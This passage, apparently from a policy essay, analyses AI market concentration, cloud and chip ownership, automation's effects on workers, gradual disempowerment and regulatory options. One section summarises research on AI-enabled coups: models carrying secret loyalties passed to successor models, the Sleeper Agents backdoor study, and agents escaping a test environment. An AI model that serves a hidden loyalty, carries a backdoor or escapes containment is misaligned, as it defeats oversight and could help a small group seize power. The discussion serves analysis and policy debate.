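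Comparing countries gives limited evidence about whether companies do more when regulators can reach them. American regulators can't easily reach the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul, and none of the three had published a framework by late 2025. But Mistral, a French company covered by the European Union's AI Act, hadn't published one either.

A better test may come if Congress overrides the state laws and puts little in their place. Developers would then face a much weaker legal threat while their models continue to improve. If they still delay models that fail their own tests, the threat of regulation can't have been the main reason for their restraint. If the delays stop, people who want to rely on voluntary promises will have to maintain the threat of a law.

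## Does competition keep power dispersed?

A company that breaks its promises could still lose its customers if they have somewhere else to go. Suppose a hospital buys software that writes up doctors' notes. The firm that sells it rents an AI model from a frontier developer, the developer rents computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. The hospital may have 50 products to choose from, but that gives it little protection if all 50 depend on the same model, or if every good model runs on a few companies' computers. Competition is currently strong among developers trying to build the best model, but much weaker among suppliers of computers and chips.

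### How long a model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted longer than 98 days.

The lead passes between companies less often than between models. OpenAI has held five of the six longest leads, including two in a row that kept it in front for more than six months. Its o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and its o1 led for the next 98. The lead has changed companies more often since then. By Epoch AI's scores, Google took it in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. Some of these changes mean very little. In December, OpenAI's new model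 scored 153.7 to Google's 153.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

Businesses switch between language model providers, as supporters of the market would hope, but their spending has become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of this spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Together, the three companies went from 69% of the market to 88%.

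Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, according to Epoch AI. A hospital in France can choose between several excellent models, but the US government has power over all the companies that make them.

### Catching up on a smaller budget

Followers can catch up using much less computation than the leaders did. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored about the same with roughly 1/86 of the calculations. Followers have an advantage because they can study what the leaders did and sometimes train on the leaders' outputs.

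Cheap imitation pushes prices down. In January 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. But these figures are for a fixed level of ability, and a developer can still charge a lot for a new model that nobody has matched.

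### Why a lag of a few months matters

How long a developer can do this depends on how far behind the alternatives are. Epoch AI has measured several lags:

| What is behind | How far behind the best models |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability (January to May 2026) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight models, hacking (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models, general ability (average since 2023) | 7 months |
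| Models that fit on consumer graphics cards (August 2025) | A year or less |

To get the first figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date when no closed model was significantly better. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. That beat GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 in November 2025. By raw score, open-weight models were therefore about five months behind when Kimi K2.6 was released. Epoch's main method counts narrow differences as ties, which shortens the average lag.

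The gap averaged three months between 2023 and October 2025, so it has grown slightly. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Developers also sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

When open-weight models lag the leading models by only a few months, customers who leave the leading companies over high prices can switch to a model about as good as the one they were satisfied with a few months ago. If the lag were four years, they might have to stay and pay the high prices. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that if a follower stayed four months behind, the leading companies would have only four months to sell an exclusive product.

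It would also give defenders only four months to prepare for any dangerous abilities the product had. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

A short lag offers less protection when only the first to succeed gets the reward. If two drug companies are looking for the same molecule, the one with the better AI may find and patent it within four months, and the other gains nothing by catching up later.

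### A downloaded model still needs computers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but they also need hardware to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, about as many as Kimi K2, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so it takes at least 13 just to load the model. If each costs $3 an hour to rent, that comes to about $340,000 a year, which a large hospital could afford but a family doctor couldn't.

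Running many copies of the model takes far more chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That would be enough to run very roughly 130,000 copies. If the hospital and OpenAI had identical models, OpenAI could still put roughly 130,000 copies to work on research, sales and lobbying, compared with the hospital's one.

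Most users of open-weight models don't need to own chips. Several hosting companies may offer the same model, and competition between them keeps the price close to the cost of running it. An open-weight model therefore protects users well against a developer that raises its prices or cuts them off. It doesn't protect them against a shortage of computers, because the hosts depend on suppliers for theirs.

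### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from its own chips. Those chips therefore make up about 19% of the world total, which leaves at most 81% for Nvidia.

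Nvidia has real competition, but mostly from companies large enough to design their own chips. Nearly all of these companies, including Nvidia, rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make their most advanced designs. Epoch AI notes that four or five large customers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which gives them some power over Nvidia that a start-up buying 100 chips doesn't have.

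The companies that build the best models don't yet use most of this computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. But these two companies have been growing faster than the industry. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

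Epoch offers this as a simple illustration, and that pace may not be sustainable. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the two companies used most of the supply, the speed at which the world could make more chips would limit their growth.

### A concentration index for the cloud

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market split equally among ten companies scores 10 × 10², or 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

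ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* gives shares of the world cloud market for the third quarter of 2026, as estimated by the analysts at Synergy Research Group:

| Company | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 4 |
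| Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **76** | **1,342** |

Smaller companies share the other 24%. Even if there were only six of them, with 4% each, they would add 6 × 4², or 96, to the index. The index is therefore between about 1,340 and 1,440, below the threshold. If Microsoft and Google merged, it would rise by 2 × 19 × 16, or 608, to well above the threshold.

The cloud market has become slightly less concentrated. The squared market shares of the three largest companies now add up to 1,293 points, down from 1,410 a year earlier. They then had 29%, 20% and 13% of the market, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Newer companies that specialise in AI computing had 5% of the market in early 2026 and a much larger share of the AI part, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026).

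But AI makes up only about a third of the cloud market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The index also leaves out the computers that Google and Meta keep for their own use, and it counts Anthropic as an independent competitor to Amazon and Google, although Anthropic rents most of its computers from them.

### Suppliers that are also investors

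Companies that look like rivals often own parts of one another. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, so it profits whether a customer chooses OpenAI or Anthropic.

In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. It worried that companies that control essential inputs could keep them from rivals. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, staff at America's Federal Trade Commission found that some developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. They also found that such deals could make it harder for developers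 to switch cloud providers and could give investors sensitive information.

But ownership doesn't always bring control. The British authority later decided that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI has since signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon too. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, and part of another, from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year. xAI would have refused if it had wanted to deny Anthropic computing power.

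These deals are good evidence that a well-funded developer can find a supplier. Smaller customers may struggle, since the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. When computers are scarce, suppliers can choose their customers, and they may put their own AI divisions first.

### Applications

Applications are the easiest market to enter. A few programmers can build a note-taking product on a rented model and switch to another if its developer treats them badly. Good substitutes exist for a lot of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

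But reaching customers is harder than building the product. If the hospital already pays Microsoft for its office software, Microsoft can add a note-taker to the package at no extra charge. The start-up's note-taker then has to be much better than Microsoft's. A developer can also launch its own note-taker and compete with the start-up it supplies.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expects the AI industry to become less competitive. It argues that large technology companies control computing power, training data, models and the routes to customers, so they can "effectively pick winners and losers". So far, this prediction fits the ownership of chips but fits the cloud market less well, and the ranking of the leading models still changes every few months.

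### What $1 million can do against $725 billion

In May 2025, Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, launched fast grants for open-source AI tools that help people think for themselves. The pool was $1 million, part of it in computing credits (FIRE, 2025). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about 725,000 times the size of the grant pool.

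Grants on this scale can't buy a meaningful share of the world's computers. A typical grant is at most $10,000, which would rent the 13 chips in the earlier example for about 11 days. Such grants are even further from funding a rival to the leading developers. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Leicht estimated that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier project. He thought the countries could afford it, but that no treasury was likely to agree to pay.

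The grants may still be useful despite this ratio. The $725 billion includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses, and most of the rest goes on equipment, whereas a grant pays for software that people can copy for free. Linux, the free operating system, began as one student's hobby in 1991 and now runs most of the world's cloud servers. A tool that made it easy to switch AI models could help millions of customers, even if it cost only $10,000 to build.

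Linux also shows the limit of this approach, since it spread control over software without spreading ownership of the machines that run it. Companies everywhere can use Linux without permission, and it has made them much less dependent on operating system vendors. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google still have 61% of the cloud market, and a great many of their servers run Linux.

### How a lead could become lasting

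Followers have kept up partly because research has depended on people, who change jobs, publish papers and study rivals' products. They could fall behind if AI does most of the research, since the company with the best model could use it to build an even better one. Amodei thinks AI has already begun to help build better models.

Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B, and each makes one unit of progress a month. A's newest model then doubles the speed of A's research. Four months later, B builds an equally good model and doubles its speed too. By then A is eight units ahead instead of four, but still only four months ahead, because B now covers eight units in four months. If this kept happening, the gap in ability would keep growing while the lag in months stayed the same.

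The lag itself grows only if something stops B from doing what A did. A might stop selling its best models, so B can no longer study them. Leicht doubts that followers will always have this access, and thinks a 12-month lead may be more realistic than a four-month one. A might also use its profits to buy most of the new chips. Or it could use its larger advantage during those four months to do something B can't reverse, such as sabotaging B's computers.

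There are good reasons to doubt that AI will speed up research that much. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half for thinking and programming and half for waiting while experiments run on chips. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 days, so research is less than twice as fast. Later discoveries may also be harder to make than earlier ones.

Even if chips limit the speed of research, power could still become concentrated. The company with the most chips would have the advantage, and computing power is already more concentrated than good models are.

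### Using AI to seize power

A company can lead a market for decades without being able to overthrow a government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group overthrow even a democratic government.

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If AI can do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance that nobody exposes it rises to about 99%.

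Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI developer could give a model a secret loyalty. The model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helps to build, and the armed forces could adopt those models without knowing about it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

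Competition helps most against exclusive access, because other groups with similar AI could notice a coup plot and resist it. It helps less against secret loyalties if the army buys all its AI from one supplier. It may do nothing to stop a head of state who wants obedient machines, because having more developers to choose from makes him more likely to find one willing to sell them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to build AI that refuses to help with coups, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several bodies to share access to the most powerful systems.

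No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI much more capable than what armies use now. Soldiers still control most weapons. A plotter would also have to trust the AI, which could be a mistake, given that OpenAI couldn't keep its own agents inside a test environment in July.

Secret loyalties are at least partly plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than secretly serving one person's interests for years.

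### What evidence would settle the matter

The public index can't show a lead that a company holds in unreleased models. Outside evaluators with access to those models could report how far each developer's best internal model is ahead of what its rivals have. If AI does more and more of the research and rivals stay a few months behind, the fear of a lasting lead will look exaggerated. If one company gets more than a year ahead of rivals with similar numbers of chips, AI-driven research is probably the reason.

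If OpenAI and Anthropic are using about 40% of computing power by the middle of 2028, as in Epoch's illustration, newcomers will have much less left to rent. It would be an even worse sign if cloud companies began refusing developers that compete with their own AI divisions, or if those developers could get computing power only by giving up equity. But if a new developer reached the frontier without money from a cloud company or a chipmaker, that would be strong evidence that the market is still open.

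Market shares are a poor guide to the danger of a coup. It would be more useful to know how many developers supply AI systems to a country's armed forces, whether anyone independent has checked those systems for hidden loyalties, and how many people would still have to agree before the systems used force.

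## Would the market automate people in harmful ways?

A ruler who can replace soldiers with machines needs fewer people to obey him. Employers may replace people for ordinary commercial reasons, and competition can push them to do it faster, because a firm that keeps its staff may lose business to one that doesn't. People who worry about this often run three claims together:

- Firms replace workers even when society as a whole loses.
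- Society gains, but nobody pays the workers who lose.
- Once nobody needs people's work, they lose their political influence too.

Any one of these could be true without the others.

### One worker and two prices for AI

Suppose an insurance company pays a claims handler $100,000 a year. If she lost this job, she would find another where she produced and earned $60,000 a year. An AI system can do her current job equally well.

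| | AI costs 95 | AI costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Gains 5 | Gains 50 |
| The worker | Loses 40 | Loses 40 |
| Society | Loses 35 | Gains 10 |

The company compares the cost of the AI with her wage, so it replaces her at either price. But if she stays in the job, society gives up only the 60 she would produce elsewhere, so spending 95 on chips and electricity to replace her wastes 35.

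A wage bargain would prevent this waste. She would rather stay for any wage above 60, and the company would rather keep her at any wage below the 95 that AI costs. If they agree on 80, the company saves 20 instead of 5, and she loses 20 instead of 40.

When AI costs 50, no such wage exists, because she won't accept less than 60 and the company won't pay more than 50. The company could give her 40 in compensation and still be 10 better off, but it has no commercial reason to, so the market alone won't compensate people who lose from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) argues that under plausible conditions a government could compensate them without distorting the economy.

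### Why the wage bargain often fails

Economists call the extra 40 in her pay a rent, meaning pay above what a worker could get elsewhere. High pay isn't always a rent. A surgeon who earns 400 and could earn 400 at another hospital receives no rent.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study AI and other machines that compete with workers who do receive rents. They show that firms have the most reason to automate the jobs with the largest rents, although society would benefit from having more people in those jobs. The bargain in the example fails if the wage can't easily fall. Some employers pay extra so that staff will work hard to keep their jobs, and a claims handler whose pay dropped to 80 might become careless. Union contracts, licensing rules and social norms can also keep pay up. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that the problem disappears if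 workers and firms bargain efficiently over pay and jobs together.

They estimate that between 1980 and 2016, automation pushed American workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than the workers could otherwise earn. Firms' savings from automation raised the country's productivity by 3% over that period, but the loss of these jobs offset 60% to 90% of that gain.

These figures cover robots and office software, and they depend on indirect measures of rents, such as how far people's pay falls after a layoff and how rarely they quit. If some of the extra pay was a reward for skill, automation wasted less than Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate.

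Cheaper AI also makes this kind of waste less likely. If a worker earns 100, 35% more than the roughly 74 she could earn elsewhere, replacing her is wasteful only if the AI costs between 74 and 100. AI that costs 10 would be well worth using, but she would still lose 26. As AI gets cheaper, the concern shifts from firms automating too much toward nobody compensating the workers who lose out.

Firms may still automate too quickly. Beraja and Zorzi model displaced workers who need time to find new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on meanwhile. They find that slowing automation would raise welfare by 4%, and would be worthwhile even if the government had no wish to redistribute income. By contrast, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that the government doesn't need to correct firms' automation decisions if it taxes labour and capital optimally and the labour market distorts pay equally in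 every task.

### When one firm's layoffs cost its rivals

Workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that this gives firms another reason to automate too much.

Suppose ten similar firms sell to the same customers. One firm saves 70 by replacing a worker who earns 100 with AI that costs 30. She makes up 30 of her lost income from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. Her employer loses only a tenth of this, or 3.5, and its nine rivals lose the rest.

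In the model, each additional task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop at some point. With these numbers, each of the ten firms automates 1.9 times as much as would be best for the industry's profits, assuming none of them automates everything. A monopolist would automate only the amount that is best for the industry's profits, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. Competition among employers therefore makes the problem worse, even if it keeps prices down and stops any company from becoming too powerful.

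A pact between the firms to limit automation wouldn't hold, because each firm earns more by automating no matter what the other firms do. Giving workers shares in the firms reduces the excess automation but doesn't eliminate it.

All this is theory, and the basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still find too much automation when they relax that assumption. But if owners spend their profits in other industries, those industries gain customers and may hire the people who lost their jobs. The argument is most convincing if layoffs come much faster than new jobs.

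### Tools that help people and tools that replace them

Developers also decide what kind of AI to build. Suppose the AI that could replace the claims handler costs 50, but a developer could instead build an assistant that costs 5 and adds 30 to the value of her work. The assistant would make society better off by 25, and the replacement by only 10. But the company gains 50 by replacing her and at most 25 by buying the assistant, so it will pay more for the replacement. It would choose the assistant only if she accepted a wage below 75.

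The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this kind of incentive is common. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he distinguishes automation, which copies what people already do, from augmentation, which lets them do new things. He fears that people whom machines can imitate will lose their bargaining power and have no way to regain it.

He thinks researchers and managers both favour automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know those abilities are possible. Managers find it easier to give an existing task to a machine than to redesign a business. In his example, replacing a bookshop's cashiers with robots would have saved a little money, while Amazon created far more value by changing how people find and buy books. He also imagines the ancient Greeks automating all their work. They would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but far worse health and lower living standards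 than we have.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) criticises the distinction between automation and augmentation as vague and poorly tested. The objection is fair because an AI assistant that lets one claims handler do the work of two helps her but may put her colleague out of work. The distinction still makes sense for a single worker, though, because the assistant either makes her more useful to her employer or replaces her.

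Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have studied when it is worth steering developers towards tools that help workers. Their 2021 paper, *Steering Technological Progress*, gave intelligent assistants as an example. In the 2026 version, they find that steering does more good where safety nets work badly. Its benefits grow at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but beyond some point they shrink, and redistribution becomes the better policy. In the example, the assistant stops being the better choice for society once the replacement costs less than 35. Donors who pay for worker-assisting tools may therefore do the most good in the next few years.

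### What happens when nobody needs people's work

Even a fully compensated worker may lose influence. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine expect large companies to automate from the bottom up. A company would first hire fewer junior staff, then stop hiring them, and use a recession as a reason to lay off those who remain. As AI improved, it would replace managers, and a few boards may eventually replace executives with AI too. Drago and Laine propose diffusing AI to prevent this loss of influence.

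Drago and Laine then compare AI to oil. Most governments pay for schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government that gets most of its revenue from oil has less reason to do so, and many oil-rich countries have neglected their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. If a few AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, the same could happen in countries without oil. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine answer that parents' wishes won't matter much if the state has no reason to fund schools.

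Their own examples suggest that politics still matters. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think that how much such rulers spend on their people depends on what the rulers see as threats to their power.

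Norway is more encouraging. It was a strong democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still needs its people to work. Nobody knows whether a democracy would treat its citizens as well if it didn't need their work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people keep institutions working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly without trying, because governments and businesses can't function unless enough people work for them, pay taxes and buy things. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence protects us, because we have never lived without it.

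Workers receive about 60% of American output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did the work, most of that pay would go to the owners of AI, and businesses would increasingly produce what those owners wanted. People might still become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could happen without a coup, even if AI obeyed its owners. People might struggle to reverse either outcome by voting, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying.

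*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Retired people are another reason for doubt, since politicians still court them even though they do little paid work. But retired people depend on a state that needs younger workers, who expect to retire one day, and neither protection would apply if nobody worked.

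### Losing to a competitor violates no right

Suppose AI companies gradually learn to do every job better than people, and then outbid people for land and energy, paying the full price each time. The argument for stopping dangerous developers by force doesn't cover this case, because nobody has stolen anything or threatened anyone. The claims handler has no right to keep her wage, just as Rothbard's seller of razor blades had no right to keep his customers.

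Some libertarians would accept this and rely on property. People who own land can rent it to the AI companies instead of selling it, and people who own shares can live on the dividends. Some would go further and give every living person a share of whatever nobody owns yet, including resources in space.

But people often regret selling things, and an AI may be much better at persuading them to sell than they are at refusing. The law can't easily punish a persuasive offer unless it is fraudulent. Owners also need courts to protect their property, and a government that doesn't need them as workers or soldiers may not try very hard to provide that protection.

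Automation may also create externalities, or harms to third parties. Brynjolfsson points out that when people lose their jobs, their communities may suffer more crime, alcoholism and drug addiction. A libertarian would still answer that the person who commits a crime is responsible for it, not the employer who stopped paying him.

### New jobs, cheaper goods and shares

Supporters of the market have three replies that don't depend on anyone's rights. The most familiar is that new work replaces old. Brynjolfsson reports that 60% of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but so many more people flew that airlines hired more pilots. Before ChatGPT, he and two colleagues studied 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task.

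This record justifies some optimism. But new jobs may take years to appear, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that over the past four decades, new work hasn't always appeared as fast as old work disappeared. Earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. If AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person can, new occupations won't necessarily need people.

AI could also make goods cheaper, so that people need less income. If the claims handler's pay falls from 100 to 60, prices have to fall by 40% to keep her as well off. Suppose AI lowers only the price of services that used to take a quarter of her income. Even making them free wouldn't be enough, because the rest of her old spending would still cost 75 and she now earns 60. Housing is likely to remain expensive, and could become more so if data centres compete with homes for land and electricity.

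The third reply is that ordinary people could own shares in the companies that profit from AI. A worker would need $1 million in shares to replace $40,000 a year in wages at a 4% return. Norway's sovereign wealth fund would give each citizen about $12,000 a year at the same return, and few countries have saved nearly as much. Share ownership is still the most promising of these replies if AI eventually does nearly everything, because it is the only one that gives people an income without work. But it has to be widespread before wages disappear, because people will find it hard to save afterwards.

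### What employment data show so far

The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and measured how employment changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

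| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | Up about 6% |
| Everyone in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI | Up about 4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, in the three least exposed fifths | Up about 10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, in the two most exposed fifths | Down about 11% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of young people in exposed occupations is about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than fired more, which fits the first stage of Drago and Laine's prediction.

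AI may not have caused all of this. The more and less exposed occupations had already started to diverge around the time of the pandemic. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in Britain and America.

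Other studies find little effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers since late 2022. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on workers' earnings or hours.

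Some companies say AI is replacing their staff. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. But a company that hired too many people has a reason to blame AI for its layoffs.

These results are good evidence that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment so far. They are weaker evidence that it has done no harm, because unemployment figures don't count the claims handler who moves to a worse job or the graduate who works in a shop because no software company will hire him. Neither column of the first table would add anyone to those figures.

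In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that firms have adjusted by changing how many people they employ rather than by changing base pay. We would expect this if wages were too rigid for the bargain in the example. But we would see the same thing if AI had become cheaper than any wage young workers would accept, so it doesn't prove that firms are automating wastefully.

### Replacing people's judgement

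People can also lose influence by letting AI do their thinking. Many already ask chatbots for advice about money, health and politics, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to choose and explain more and more of what people read. AI's ability to change minds makes this more worrying. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

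A person who donates after a good argument has still made a choice, and the experiments don't show that AI can change people's deeper values. The comparison with canvassers matters more immediately for politics, because a campaign that needs thousands of volunteers has to support something they believe in. If AI is better than canvassers at persuading voters, a candidate with enough money could do without the volunteers.

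### What voluntary remedies have achieved

The evidence is strongest for tools that assist workers. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved the most. In the payroll data, employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly used AI to help with their work.

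But higher productivity doesn't guarantee anyone a job. If each agent solves 15% more problems and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs about 13% fewer agents. Employers can also still buy a tool that replaces agents instead of one that helps them. Salesforce, a large software company, has replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI.

Companies have experimented with shared equity for much longer. In 1994, most employees of United Airlines accepted lower pay in return for 55% of the company's shares. This deal resembled the wage bargain in the example and shows that workers will sometimes take a pay cut to protect their jobs. But United went bankrupt in 2002, and the shares became almost worthless. Workers who fear AI would be safer with shares in many companies, including those that build it, but their employer has little reason to provide such shares.

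Union contracts have achieved the most for the people they cover. In 1960, the dockworkers' union on America's West Coast agreed to let employers introduce machinery that would replace many of its members. In return, employers paid $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. This was a rare case of workers being compensated for efficient automation, as the claims handler would be if the company gave her 40 of its gain of 50. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won a contract that prevents studios from requiring them to use AI and from using it to reduce their credit or pay.

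Unions can also make wasteful automation more likely. A contract that raises pay but leaves the employer free to cut jobs gives the employer a stronger reason to buy AI. The dockers avoided this by negotiating over pay, jobs and machinery together.

Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so most have nobody to negotiate such a contract for them. The dockers and screenwriters also had bargaining power, because employers couldn't yet unload ships or write shows without them. Workers who start negotiating after AI can do their jobs will have much less of it.

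## Which coercive measures would be needed, when, and at what risk

Few workers can bargain with an employer that wants to replace them, and the public has even less leverage over a developer that ignores it. Laws can bind both employers and developers. They might range from penalizing a developer for lying to letting officials switch off most of the world's AI chips. The table lists the main options, from least to most coercive.

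| Measure | What voluntary means fail to do | What would justify it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and tort law | Make a developer pay people it deceived or harmed | Harm that victims can trace to the developer | Help comes after the damage |
| Compulsory disclosure | Show outsiders what a developer knows | Serious incidents that outsiders hear about late or never | Paperwork that reveals little |
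| Compulsory audits and insurance | Make a careless developer accept checks | Possible harm beyond what the developer could pay for | Officials use auditors for political ends |
| Antitrust | Keep essential supplies open to rivals | A supplier shuts out competitors, or large rivals merge | More competitors in a dangerous race |
| Taxes and transfers | Pay people who lose from automation | Wages fall widely and comparable jobs don't appear | People depend on the government for their income |
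| Licensing | Stop a dangerous system before anyone trains or uses it | Harm that could happen before release, or that nobody could reverse | Regulatory capture and political favouritism |
| Limits on computing power, or a pause | Stop every developer at once | Signs that developers are losing control, with no milder measure likely to work in time | Whoever controls the switch controls AI |

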